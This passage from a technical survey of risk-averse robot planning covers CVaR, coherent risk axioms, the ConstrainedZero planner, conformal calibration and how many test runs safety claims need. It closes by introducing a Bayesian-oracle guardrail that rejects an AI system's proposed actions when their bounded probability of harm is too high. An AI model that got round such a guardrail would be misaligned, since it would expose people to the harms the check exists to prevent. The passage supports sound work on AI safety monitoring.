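Here $w$ is a trial threshold. The expectation is the average amount by which losses exceed $w$, and dividing by α turns it into an average over the worst runs only. VaR is always one of the thresholds that give the minimum.

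Take two plans that each fail 1% of the time and otherwise lose nothing. One loses 10 when it fails and the other loses 1,000:

| Measure | Failure costs 10 | Failure costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 1% | 1% |
| VaR at the worst 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Expected loss | 0.1 | 10 |
| CVaR at the worst 5% | 2 | 200 |

A chance constraint doesn't distinguish between the two plans, because each fails in 1% of runs. VaR doesn't either, because more than 95% of runs lose nothing and so it is zero for both. CVaR is the average loss over the worst 5% of runs, which are the 1% that fail and another 4% that lose nothing. It is 0.01 × 10 / 0.05 = 2 for one plan and 0.01 × 1,000 / 0.05 = 200 for the other.

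In this table CVaR is 20 times the expected loss, so both rank the plans in the same order. Their rankings differ when a robot chooses between a certain loss of 2 and a 1% chance of losing 100. The gamble has the lower expected loss, 1 instead of 2, but the higher CVaR, 20 instead of 2.

CVaR can also fail to distinguish between robots with very different failure rates. If each failure counts as a loss of 10, the CVaR over the worst 5% of runs is 10 both for a robot that fails 5% of the time and for one that fails half the time, because all of those worst runs are failures.

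### Four conditions for a risk measure

*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposed four axioms for measuring financial risk. A measure ρ is coherent if it satisfies all four.

| Axiom | Condition | Meaning for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $X\le Y$ in every outcome, $\rho(X)\le\rho(Y)$ | A route that never costs more than another can't be riskier |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(X+c)=\rho(X)+c$ | A certain extra cost, such as fuel, adds exactly that amount to the risk |
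| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(kX)=k\rho(X)$ for $k\ge 0$ | Counting losses in cents instead of euros leaves the ranking of routes unchanged |
| Subadditivity | $\rho(X+Y)\le\rho(X)+\rho(Y)$ | Two tasks together are no riskier than the sum of their separate risks |

Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, brought this approach to robotics, where they thought what makes a good risk measure had received little attention. They argue that a robot's risk measure should satisfy certain axioms to count as rational. The measures that satisfy these axioms are distortion risk metrics, which are averages, such as CVaR, that can give bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone also warn of pitfalls in measures that roboticists commonly use.

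Adding the variance to the expected loss penalises uncertainty, but it violates monotonicity. A certain loss of 10 scores 10, while an even chance of losing 10 or nothing scores 5 + 25 = 30. A robot that minimises this measure would choose the certain loss, although the alternative is never worse.

VaR violates subadditivity, the requirement that the combined risk not exceed the sum of the separate risks. If a robot has two independent tasks, each with a 4% chance of losing 100, VaR at the worst 5% is zero for each task. But the chance of at least one loss is 7.8%, so VaR for the pair is 100. An engineer who approved each task by its own VaR would miss this risk. CVaR is 80 for each task and about 103 for the pair, which is less than the sum of 160. Because CVaR is subadditive, engineers can limit it for each part of a system and know that the total CVaR won't exceed the sum of those limits.

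Positive homogeneity is more debatable, because losing ten times as much may be more than ten times as bad, for instance if the larger loss would end the mission. A designer can keep the axiom and include the extra harm in the loss itself, or use a measure that violates it.

### Exponential weights and payoff thresholds

The best-known measure of that second kind is the exponential, or entropic, criterion:

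$$\rho_\theta(X)=\frac{1}{\theta}\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\theta X}\big]$$

A larger θ gives more weight to large losses, and as θ approaches zero the criterion approaches the expected loss. With θ = 0.01, the measured risk is about 1.7 for a 1% chance of losing 100 and about 540 for a 1% chance of losing 1,000, so making the loss ten times as large makes the risk over 300 times as large. θ also depends on the units, so a designer who switched from euros to cents would have to divide it by 100. It is therefore at least as hard to choose as a penalty weight.

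A limit on the probability of a low total payoff is closer to a chance constraint. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* motivates it with a policy that earns 10,000 with probability 1% and otherwise nothing. Its expected payoff is 100, slightly more than the 99 from a policy that earns 100 with probability 99%. If the designer requires a payoff of at least 100 in 95% of runs, only the second policy qualifies. This requirement is essentially a limit on VaR, and it has the same weakness of treating a payoff of 99 as no better than ruin.

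The paper shows how to turn such a limit into an ordinary chance constraint. The designer adds the step number and the payoff so far to the state, and puts every final state whose payoff is too low in the failure set. RAO* could then solve the problem, but the paper points out that the algorithm may understate the risk if it has to stop early, because it makes an optimistic assumption about unexplored branches. In the paper's example, the risk limit is two-thirds, and an unfinished search gives an estimated risk of one-quarter for a policy whose real risk is three-quarters.

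The paper's own planner, RAMCP, makes the opposite assumption and treats every unexplored future as a failure. It lowers its estimate of the achievable risk only as simulations reach the required payoff. If the agent must act early, its probability of a low payoff is at most the larger of that estimate and the user's limit. When the planner can't guarantee the limit, it can report this and follow the lowest-risk policy it has found.

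The tests included a maze robot problem with 67,584 states, in which tasks could succeed or go wrong. Under a risk limit of 41%, the planner averaged a payoff of 1,167 when it could choose at random and 645 when it could not. A limit that loose would be of little use for a safety requirement, but the gap shows how much banning random choices can lower the payoff.

### Once over the run or at every step

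A designer who chooses CVaR must also decide when to apply it. Static CVaR applies once, to the total loss of the whole run. If a robot loses 100 only when two unlucky events happen in succession, each with probability 10%, the loss has a probability of 1%. Static CVaR over the worst 10% of runs is then 0.01 × 100 / 0.1 = 10.

Iterated CVaR applies CVaR at each step, working back from the end. Once the first event has happened, the robot has a 10% chance of losing 100, so CVaR at the worst 10% is 100. If the first event does not happen, CVaR is zero. At the start, the robot has a 10% chance of reaching the situation valued at 100, so CVaR is again 100. The robot therefore treats a 1% chance of the loss as certain. If the loss required five such events in a row, its probability would be 1 in 100,000 and static CVaR would be 0.01, but iterated CVaR would still be 100.

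The advantage of the iterated form is that it is time consistent. Suppose that after the first event the robot can pay 50 to remove the remaining danger:

| Plan after the first event | Static CVaR at the start | Static CVaR after the event | Iterated CVaR at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Pay 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With static CVaR, the robot plans to carry on but abandons that plan as soon as the first event happens. With iterated CVaR, it plans from the start to pay and keeps to that plan, but this means paying 50 to avoid an expected loss of 10.

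The robot can also make the static plan consistent by changing α as it goes, much like the cost limits that rise after bad news in the cave. In this example, the worst 10% of runs are those in which the first event happens, so after that event the robot should count every remaining outcome, using α = 100%, and carry on. Working out the right α for every possible situation is much harder in a realistic problem.

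The exponential criterion gives the same value whether the robot applies it once or at each step, because the exponential of a sum is a product and the steps can be evaluated separately. With θ = 0.01, the two-event danger has a value of 1.7 either way.

### Planning with iterated CVaR

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function*, built the iterated form into planners that search during the mission. Each action's value is its immediate cost, averaged over the present belief, plus the CVaR of what may follow:

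$$Q(b,a)=c(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[V(b')\big]$$

The next belief $b'$ is uncertain because it depends on the next observation. The planner therefore concentrates on the observations that would leave it worst off.

They adapted two tree-search planners for continuous problems, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW. The usual versions keep a running average of simulated results. CVaR depends on the whole distribution, so the new versions recompute it after each simulation from the stored values of the next beliefs. The new versions also explore more, because at α = 0.1 only the worst tenth of the results affects an action's value, so the planner needs more results. The bonus for trying a neglected action grows with $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, which makes it about three times as large at α = 0.1 as at α = 1.

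The tests used α = 0.1, four seconds of planning per step and 200 runs per planner. In LaserTag the agent pursues an opponent with a noisy range sensor, and in LightDark it has to find its way where the quality of its observations depends on its position. The scores are iterated CVaR, so lower is better:

| Problem | POMCPOW | With iterated CVaR | PFT-DPW | With iterated CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
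| LaserTag | 15.06 | 12.47 | 26.04 | 16.33 |
| LightDark | 25.73 | 16.72 | 37.68 | 18.52 |

The reductions range from 17% to 51%, but they are in the score that the new planners optimise. The score is also a rough estimate, based on only five sampled beliefs at each branch and a horizon of three steps. With five samples, the worst 10% is the worst sample.

The paper's guarantees are for two simpler algorithms, one that evaluates a given policy and one that tries every action with a fixed number of samples. With high probability, the error stays below a bound that shrinks as the number of samples grows. But with $n$ steps left, the bound contains the factor

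$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{n-k}{\alpha^{k}}$$

For three steps, this factor is 6 at α = 1 and 123 at α = 0.1. For ten steps, it rises from 55 to more than a billion. The guarantee is therefore useful in practice only for very short plans or mild risk aversion, and it doesn't cover the tree-search planners in the tests.

### Faster estimates of the worst runs

Static CVaR avoids this compounding, but estimating it can require many simulations with a detailed sensor model. In *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees*, Pariente and Indelman (2026) show how to simulate with a model that needs less computation and still bound the CVaR of the total cost under the detailed one.

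The bounds depend on ε, the largest possible difference between the two models in the probability that the total cost stays below any given amount. If $Y$ is the cost in the cheap model and $x_{\max}$ the largest possible cost, then for ε below α the upper bound is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X)\le\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\,x_{\max}+\Big(1-\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha-\epsilon}(Y)$$

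For example, suppose the simplified model gives a 5% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02. The upper bound is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 62.5 = 70, because the true probability of the loss could be as high as 7%. The lower bound is 30, because the true probability could be as low as 3%. If another action has a lower bound above 70, the planner can discard that action without running the detailed model.

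The designers can measure the difference between the sensor models in advance, at a sample of states. During the mission, the robot only reweights these stored measurements according to where it expects to be.

The differences add up over the run. If each step contributes 0.01, ε reaches 0.1 after ten steps, and the upper bound at α = 0.1 becomes the largest possible cost, which is useless to the planner. Some steps may contribute nothing. For example, in a LightDark problem where the robot receives no observations in the dark, a simplified sensor model causes no error there.

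When ε reaches α, Pariente and Indelman propose using the largest and smallest costs found in simulation. In their illustration, a safe path costs about 2 and a path through an obstacle about 200, so the planner can still distinguish them. This is risky because simulations can miss the rare, severe losses that CVaR is supposed to account for. A catastrophe with a probability of 0.1% has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 simulations. Using the theoretical maximum cost would be safer, although it gives a looser bound.

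Pariente and Indelman report that in tests on several POMDPs, the bounds reliably separated safe policies from dangerous ones and saved substantial computing time.

### Danger hidden in the present belief

Both formulations average the immediate cost over the belief before they apply CVaR. This can make a robot averse to information in the same way that a renewed risk limit can.

For example, a machine might have a 10% chance of a hidden fault. Running it costs 100 if it is faulty and nothing otherwise, while stopping it costs 30. A free test would reveal the fault. Without the test, the average cost of running the machine is 10, and iterated CVaR is also 10 because no observation can change the belief. With the test, the planner stops the machine only if it is faulty. This leaves a 10% chance of paying 30, so CVaR over the worst 10% of outcomes is 30. The planner therefore refuses the test,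 although taking it would reduce the expected cost from 10 to 3 and prevent the failure. Static CVaR gives the same result if the planner adds up costs already averaged over its beliefs.

Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, criticise this averaging because it can hide dangerous states. Their alternative applies CVaR to the hidden state at each step and averages over the future in the ordinary way:

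$$Q(b,a)=\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[c(s,a)\;\text{for}\;s\sim b\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(b')\big]$$

Here is how the formulations value the machine at α = 0.1:

| What the planner minimises | Value without test | Value with test | Takes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 10 | 3 | Yes |
| Iterated CVaR | 10 | 30 | No |
| Static CVaR of belief-averaged costs | 10 | 30 | No |
| CVaR of the immediate cost | 30 | 3 | Yes |

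Without a test, the planner in the last row would stop the machine, since running the machine has a CVaR of 100. A free test can never make the planner worse off, because the average CVaR after an observation is at most the CVaR before it, as proved in the paper.

Any standard POMDP planner can use this formulation by changing only its cost calculation. The error from sampling future beliefs no longer depends on α. The error from representing the belief by a finite set of sampled states, or particles, still includes a factor of 1/α, but that factor applies only once instead of compounding at every step.

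The drawback is that the robot is averse only to the risk from what it can't see. If it observes both unlucky events before it incurs the loss of 100, this formulation gives the danger a value of 1, its ordinary expected loss. A robot with perfect sensors would therefore be indifferent to risk. Pariente and Indelman acknowledge that the method doesn't directly control the worst total costs and may underestimate them when costs at different steps are strongly related.

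They tested it on four problems with 500 runs per planner, α = 0.1 and 200 particles. These are the results for the versions based on POMCPOW, with dangerous encounters per run and the average return in the worst 10% of runs:

| Problem | Encounters: standard | Iterated CVaR | Immediate-cost CVaR | Worst 10%: standard | Iterated CVaR | Immediate-cost CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 2.28 | 0.31 | 0.45 | −451.9 | −76.6 | −86.2 |
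| Pushing an object | 2.79 | 2.18 | 1.66 | −44.9 | −33.1 | −22.4 |
| LaserTag | 4.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | −83.2 | −11.4 | −11.5 |
| PacMan | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.57 | −67.6 | −41.6 | −45.5 |

Both risk-averse planners were much safer than the standard one in LightDark and LaserTag. The iterated version had a better average over the worst 10% of runs than the new method in three of the four problems, although the paper claims that the new method was best in all four. The margins are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals for them. Still, the authors had tuned every planner to minimise the new method's objective, which should have favoured the new method. The evidence for the new method is stronger with PFT-DPW, where it had the fewest dangerous encounters in all four problems.

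In the pushing task, where the robot has to move an object past an obstacle, the new planner was safer but reached the goal in only 33% of runs, compared with 64% for the standard planner and 71% for the iterated one. The penalty for danger is random in all four problems, so the results probably reflect an aversion to random penalties as well as to hidden states.

### Choosing a level

A risk level such as "the worst 5% of runs" is easier to explain than a penalty weight. It doesn't depend on the units of reward, and it always lies between 0 and 1. When the level α is 1, CVaR is the ordinary average loss, and as α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible loss.

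The choice of α may also matter less than expected. In LaserTag, the immediate-cost planner based on PFT-DPW had nearly the same score at every level from 0.01 to 0.5. The danger zone gives a reward of 10 nine times out of ten and a loss of 90 otherwise, so its average reward is zero. CVaR assigns it a cost of 90 at α = 0.1 and 10 at α = 0.5, so the planner has reason to avoid it at both levels, which partly explains the similar scores. The choice of α would matter more in a problem where entering the danger zone brought a gain on average.

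However, α doesn't replace the penalty weight, because the designer still has to say how large a loss a failure is. If a robot earns a certain reward $g$ and loses λ with probability $p$, minimising CVaR means maximising

$$g-\lambda\min\left\{1,\frac{p}{\alpha}\right\}$$

When $p$ is below α, this is the ordinary penalty with a weight of λ/α, so halving α has the same effect as doubling λ. When $p$ is above α, increasing it further does not increase the penalty.

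For the rescue robot, at α = 5% and with certain rewards, the side passage beats staying outside only if λ is below 10, and beats the main hall only if λ is above about 43. No combination of α and λ makes the robot take the side passage, but a limit on CVaR would. If each failure counts as a loss of 1, limiting CVaR at the worst 10% to 0.5 limits the probability of failure to 5%, which is a chance constraint stated with two numbers instead of one.

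The same α can also mean very different degrees of caution. For the two unlucky events, an α of 10% gave a value of 10 when the robot applied it to the whole run and 100 when it applied it at each step. To get 10 from the iterated form, the designer would have to raise α to about 32%, and a longer run would need a different α. The risk is also hard to estimate when α is very small. With 200 equally weighted particles, the worst 10% of a belief contains 20 particles and the worst 1% contains only two.

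CVaR is most useful where losses have a natural unit, such as money. Pariente and Indelman give the example of an automated trader, whose owner cares about the size of the worst losses and would find it unnatural to describe them as forbidden states. To use CVaR for a robot that might kill a bystander, the designer would first have to assign a numerical loss to the death, whereas a chance constraint needs only the highest acceptable probability of it.

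## Carbon storage and a learned estimate of failure

A company that stores carbon dioxide underground injects it into porous rock beneath a layer that gas can't easily pass through. The company knows the shape of that layer only from a few boreholes and noisy measurements, and if it misjudges the shape, the gas may leak. It can treat each project as a POMDP with a limit on the probability of a leak, but a planner like RAO* can't compute the execution risk exactly, because the layer's possible shapes form a continuous range.

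Moss and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the risk. Their planner, ConstrainedZero, extends BetaZero, which adapts the methods of the game-playing program AlphaZero to POMDPs. BetaZero's network takes a summary of the belief and predicts the belief's value and the most promising actions. ConstrainedZero's network also predicts the probability that the run will fail.

The summary contains the mean and standard deviation of each unknown quantity, so beliefs with different risks can have the same summary. Suppose a robot has to stop within 1 metre of position 0. If it is equally likely to be at −5 or 5, and can't be anywhere else, stopping always fails. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between −8.7 and 8.7, stopping succeeds about 11% of the time. Both beliefs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, so the network would give them the same estimate.

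### Three test problems

The first test is Jamgochian and colleagues' LightDark problem without the cliff. The lit area is at position 10, and the agent again has to stop within 1 of position 0. Stopping anywhere else is a failure.

The second test is a much simplified version of ACAS X. The aircraft can change its vertical speed by 5 metres per second in either direction or leave it unchanged. The run fails if the other aircraft is within 50 metres vertically when the two meet. The first alert and any reversal each reduce the reward by 1.

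The storage problem comes from *A POMDP Model for Safe Geological Carbon Sequestration* (Corso, Zechner and colleagues, 2022). Injected gas rises and collects under the high points of the rock layer. When one pocket fills, gas spills into the next, and gas that reaches a fault at either edge escapes. The agent decides where to drill, how fast to inject, when to take measurements and when to stop. It earns a reward for trapped gas, and Moss and colleagues count any leak as a failure.

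Corso and colleagues had used a penalty for leaks instead of a limit. They compared several planners on ten simulated reservoirs:

| Planner | Reservoirs that leaked | Share of capacity used |
|---|---|---|
| Treats its best guess about the rock as certain | 5 of 10 | 70% |
| Follows an expert's fixed measurement schedule | 1 of 10 | 82% |
| POMDP planner with a basic belief update | 2 of 10 | 58% |
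| POMDP planner with a better belief update | 0 of 10 | 27% |

The last two planners used the same search method, but the basic belief update made the agent overconfident about the rock. The planner that prevented every leak left almost three-quarters of the capacity empty. A company might well accept a small risk of a leak to use more of the storage space.

### Learning from failed runs

ConstrainedZero learns by repeating three steps:

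1. It plans and simulates many runs with the current network.
2. It labels each belief in a run with 1 if the run failed at that point or later, and with 0 otherwise.
3. It retrains the network to predict these labels, the total reward and the actions that the search preferred.

For a label $e$ and a predicted probability $p$, the training loss is $-e\ln p-(1-e)\ln(1-p)$. If 3 of 100 runs from similar beliefs fail, the average loss is lowest at $p = 0.03$. The network can therefore learn a probability even though each run either fails or doesn't.

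That probability applies to the policy that produced the runs, so the estimate may be wrong if the agent later behaves differently. Rare failures are also hard to learn to predict. If one run in 10,000 fails, 10,000 training runs would contain about one failure.

During a mission, the planner searches a tree of possible futures and uses the network's estimates where the search stops. It combines the immediate failure probability $p$ with the later failure probability $p'$:

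$$p\leftarrow p+\delta(1-p)p'$$

With δ = 1, this is the usual formula for the probability that at least one of two independent events happens. But failures at different steps often have a common cause, as in the earlier example of a machine with a hidden fault, and then the formula can give the wrong risk. RAO* avoids this by removing the failed states from the belief first.

The assumption does no harm in LightDark or collision avoidance, where a run can fail only at its last step. It is more doubtful in storage, where each injection could cause a leak and the risk from each depends on the same hidden rock. However, sensors at the edges of Corso and colleagues' model detect every leak. After a step without a leak, the agent can rule out the states in which gas escaped, which should remove most of the error if a leak ends the run.

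A δ below 1 gives later failures less weight. At δ = 0.9, for example, a failure certain to happen ten steps ahead counts as a risk of 35%.

### A threshold above the limit

For each action, the planner averages the risk estimates from its simulations and compares the result, $F(b,a)$, with a threshold. Among the actions that pass, the search favours those with a high value and those that the network recommends but the search has seldom tried.

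With a fixed threshold, there may be beliefs where no action passes. The planner's selection rule then gives every action a score of zero, so it has no reason to prefer the safest one. Moss and colleagues therefore give each belief its own threshold, which starts at the target $\Delta_0$ and changes after each simulation:

$$\Delta(b)\leftarrow\mathrm{clip}\Big(\Delta(b)+\eta\,(\mathrm{err}-\Delta_0),\ \min_a F(b,a),\ \max_a F(b,a)\Big)$$

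Here err is 1 if the latest risk estimate was above the threshold and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. "Clip" keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest risk estimates at that belief. The planner uses the larger of $\Delta(b)$ and $\Delta_0$ when it selects an action, so the limit in the search can rise above the target but never fall below it.

Suppose the target is 1% and the available actions have estimated risks of 4%, 9% and 30%. Clipping immediately raises the threshold to 4%, which allows only the first action. The gradual adjustment is much slower. Moss and colleagues used η = 0.00001 for their main results, so even 1,000 consecutive estimates above the threshold would raise it by less than one percentage point. Clipping therefore probably accounts for most of the changes in the threshold, and the planner roughly follows the rule of staying within the limit if possible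 and otherwise taking the least risky action.

This is a sensible rule, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit. If every action has a 30% risk, the agent will still take one of them. Only an experiment can show how often that happens.

The gradual adjustment comes from a method for making predictions when conditions change, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) presented in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. A forecaster might want a range that contains a stock's volatility on 90% of days. The method widens the range after each miss and narrows it after each success. After $T$ predictions, the share of misses differs from the target α by at most

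$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\eta}{T\eta}$$

where $\alpha_1$ is the starting level. This holds for any sequence of data. But *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls it a weaker guarantee than the usual one, since it holds only on average over the whole sequence.

Moss and colleagues write that, according to this result, their threshold converges exactly to the target, but the theorem is about how often errors occur. An error in ConstrainedZero is a risk estimate above the threshold, not a failure by the agent. If the theorem applied, about 1% of the estimates at a belief would exceed its threshold in the long run, even if every estimate were close to 30%. With the step size they chose, the theorem's bound also stays above 100% until the planner has made about 99,000 updates at the same belief. They acknowledge that the risk may deviate from the target when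 the planner relies on approximations.

### Results with and without adaptation

Moss and colleagues ran each version of the planner 100 times on each problem. The targets were 1% for LightDark and collision avoidance and 5% for storage:

| Version | LightDark: failures | Return | Collision avoidance: failures | Return | Storage: failures | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConstrainedZero | 0.01 | 13.07 | 0.00 | −0.74 | 0.05 | 2.62 |
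| Fixed threshold | 0.66 | 27.47 | 0.03 | −1.00 | 0.69 | 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 0.01 | 1.86 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 6.87 |
| Network's recommended actions only | 0.01 | 12.88 | 0.00 | −0.86 | 0.06 | 2.45 |
| Value estimate only | 0.72 | 28.00 | 0.16 | −0.20 | 0.38 | 4.27 |
| Failure estimate only | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.00 | −1.62 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The full planner matched or beat its target in every test. With a fixed threshold, which is a stricter rule, the failure rate rose to about two-thirds in LightDark and storage. The selection rule probably explains the increase. When no action met the limit, the planner with a fixed threshold did not favor the safest one, and the network was then trained on those runs.

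When the storage agent used only the failure estimate, it had no leaks and earned nothing, presumably because it avoided injecting gas, like Santana's rover that never leaves its lander. In LightDark, an agent that used only this estimate failed in 80% of runs, possibly because the network had learned how often the full planner fails and this agent followed a different policy. An estimate that works well within a planner may therefore be misleading when used alone.

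Without any search, the network's recommended actions did almost as well as the full planner. In LightDark and storage, the gap in return was about one standard error or less, so it could easily be due to chance. The full planner was clearly better only in collision avoidance. This suggests that the adaptive threshold matters mostly during training, when it determines which behaviour the network learns.

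Moss and colleagues also compared ConstrainedZero with BetaZero, which subtracts a penalty for failure from the reward. They varied the penalty from 10 to 1,000 in LightDark, where the standard penalty is 100. ConstrainedZero had a higher return than BetaZero at the same failure rate. As with the earlier comparison by Jamgochian and colleagues, perfect solvers could not produce this result, so it shows that ConstrainedZero trained better, not that a limit on failure allows better policies. BetaZero also performed well with some penalties, but a user would have had to train and test several versions to find one with a 1% failure rate.

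### What 100 runs can show

A policy with a true failure rate of 3%, three times the target, has about a one-in-five chance of failing at most once in 100 runs, so it could easily have produced the LightDark result.

The usual way to express this uncertainty is an upper bound at 95% confidence. This is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few failures:

| Test | Target | Failures in 100 runs | Upper bound on the true rate |
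|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1 | 4.7% |
| Collision avoidance | 1% | 0 | 3.0% |
| Storage | 5% | 5 | 10.2% |

All three results are consistent with their targets, but none rules out a risk at least twice its target. The paper gives the collision avoidance result as 0.00 with a standard error of 0.00. That standard error doesn't show that the result is certain, because the usual formula gives zero whenever there are no failures, however few runs there were.

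For a test without failures, the bound is easy to derive. If the true rate is $p$, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A designer therefore needs about 300 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. A single failure in those three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

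The tests are much better evidence for some of the comparisons than for others. A difference between 1 failure and 66 is far too large to be due to chance. In collision avoidance, however, failures fell only from three to zero with adaptation. If both versions were equally safe, there would be about a one-in-eight chance that all three failures came from the version with the fixed threshold.

More trials help, but they still leave a large gap. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) reports no hazardous action in 21,000 simulated trials of a rover's control system when its observations were sound. By the same formula, the hazard rate is below about one in 7,000 for that mix of conditions. The paper also has a theorem that rules out hazardous actions if the observations are sound. This stronger claim depends on the proof and that assumption.

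### Simulating rare failures

Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of runs. The designer simulates a world in which failures are more common, then gives each run a weight to correct for the change:

$$\hat P(\text{failure})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(\text{run } i)}{q(\text{run } i)}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the run in the original simulator and $q$ is its probability in the altered one. Suppose a valve jams in one run in a million, and the jam always causes a failure. The designer makes it jam in one run in ten and gives each of those failures a weight of 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001. About 100 of 1,000 runs will then fail, so the estimate will be about 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, or one in a million. The typical error is about 10%. Ordinary simulation would need about 100 million runs to be that accurate.

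The method works only if the altered simulator also produces the other important kinds of failure. If the designer makes the valve jam more often but leaves an equally rare cause of failure unchanged, 1,000 runs will almost certainly miss that second cause, and the estimate will be half the true rate.

Corso and colleagues also use importance weights, but to update the agent's belief about the rock after each measurement. This helps the agent choose safer actions, though it doesn't make rare leaks easier to count.

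### When the simulator is wrong

More runs make the estimate of the simulator's failure rate more precise, but that rate may differ from the real one. If the valve jams once in a million in the simulator but ten times in a million in reality, the estimate will be ten times too low however many runs the designer makes. Importance sampling doesn't correct this, because its weights come from the same simulator.

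The storage model represents the reservoir in two dimensions and assumes that the gas moves only by buoyancy. Corso and colleagues chose this simplification because a realistic simulator can take hours to compute one step. At an hour each, three million one-step runs would take a single computer more than 340 years. But they warn that injection can crack the rock layer above the gas or reactivate old faults, and their model includes neither. If the modelled leaks have a probability of 5% and these other causes independently add a 3% chance, the total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.97, or about 7.9%.

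ConstrainedZero uses the same simulator for training, planning and testing. If the simulator leaves out a cause of failure, the network doesn't learn to predict it, the planner doesn't try to avoid it, and the tests don't count it. Zhitnikov and Indelman criticise the method's reliance on a simulator because the error caused by differences between simulated and real data is unknown. They also point out that it isn't clear how large the network must be to estimate risk accurately, and that a large network may be slow to use.

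Varying the simulator is one way to allow for simulator error. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) does this for a system that warns a test pilot a quarter of a second before the aircraft becomes unsafe. The paper simulates many aircraft with different characteristics and treats the real one as another draw from the same distribution. This accounts for uncertainty about how the aircraft handles only if the real aircraft resembles the simulated ones.

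### Calibrating the estimate on recorded runs

A risk estimate is calibrated if about 10% of the situations it rates at 10% risk end in failure. An overall failure rate close to the target doesn't prove this, because estimates that are too high in some situations can offset estimates that are too low in others.

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) found such an error in a robot that pours rice. A model using only camera images could detect a spill after it happened, but it assigned low failure probabilities to many actions that led to one. The researchers used 50 recorded spills to set a new threshold, above which the robot switches to a fallback policy.

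They set the threshold by conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès adapted for changing conditions. The designer ranks the recorded failures by their predicted risk and sets the threshold low enough to catch the required share of them. With $k$ recorded failures, the lowest miss rate this can guarantee is $1/(k+1)$, or about 2% for 50 spills. Guaranteeing a miss rate of one in a million would take about a million recorded failures.

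*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) and *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026) both calibrate the thresholds of their conformal monitors on successful runs. This guarantees a limit on how often the monitor interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but not on how often it misses a failure, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would meet the guarantee.

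The guarantees also depend on what the designer averages over. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) plans with an approximate model of a robot and uses recorded data to correct for the model's errors. Its risk limit applies to the average over planning problems, so a 5% limit would allow a 50% risk in one problem in ten if the others had none. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) requires calibration runs in which the designer can see the true state. The deployed system also has to behave as it did in those runs, so a company that retrained its planner would have to calibrate again.

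### From simulation to hardware

Moss and colleagues tested ConstrainedZero only in simulation. *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova, 2026) reports hardware tests of a different planner. The planner has separate parts for reaching the goal, gathering information and staying safe. The safety part represents the belief with thousands of particles and changes the planned motion as little as it can while keeping the required share of particles out of danger. For example, with 8,000 particles and a 10% limit, it must keep 7,201 safe.

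In a version of LightDark with a forbidden region beside the light, their robot reached the goal safely in 99 of 100 simulated runs, compared with 56 for the best expected-cost planner they tested. They did not test ConstrainedZero, so the results don't show which of the two methods is better.

Their limit applies to each interval between measurements, so the risk can build up over a run. In another simulated problem, where the robot finds its position by bumping into walls, Vahs and colleagues allowed a 10% risk per interval because the robot would not move at all under a stricter limit. With five measurements a second for ten seconds, the guaranteed probability of staying safe throughout is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The robot stayed safe in 87 to 97% of simulated runs, far more often than the guarantee implies.

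For the hardware test, Vahs and colleagues used a platform that floats on air bearings to imitate weightlessness. After losing its cameras, the platform again had to find its way by bumping into walls, this time to reach a repair station. The information-gathering part, trained only in simulation, worked without retraining, and the safety part updated its commands 50 times a second. They illustrate three successful runs, which show that the method is fast enough for a real robot. But by the same 95% test, three runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63%.

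## An AI guardrail when the model of the world is uncertain

ConstrainedZero relies on its simulator, and the other planners also assume that the model of how the world behaves is correct and only its present state is uncertain. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and proposes a guardrail that checks each action an AI system proposes. The guardrail computes an upper bound on the probability that the action would cause harm, defined as violating a safety specification, and rejects the action if the bound is too high. The bound should hold even though nobody knows which model of the world is correct.

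### A hidden theory

Bengio and colleagues call each candidate model a theory. A theory assigns a probability to everything the system might observe and to harm after any action.

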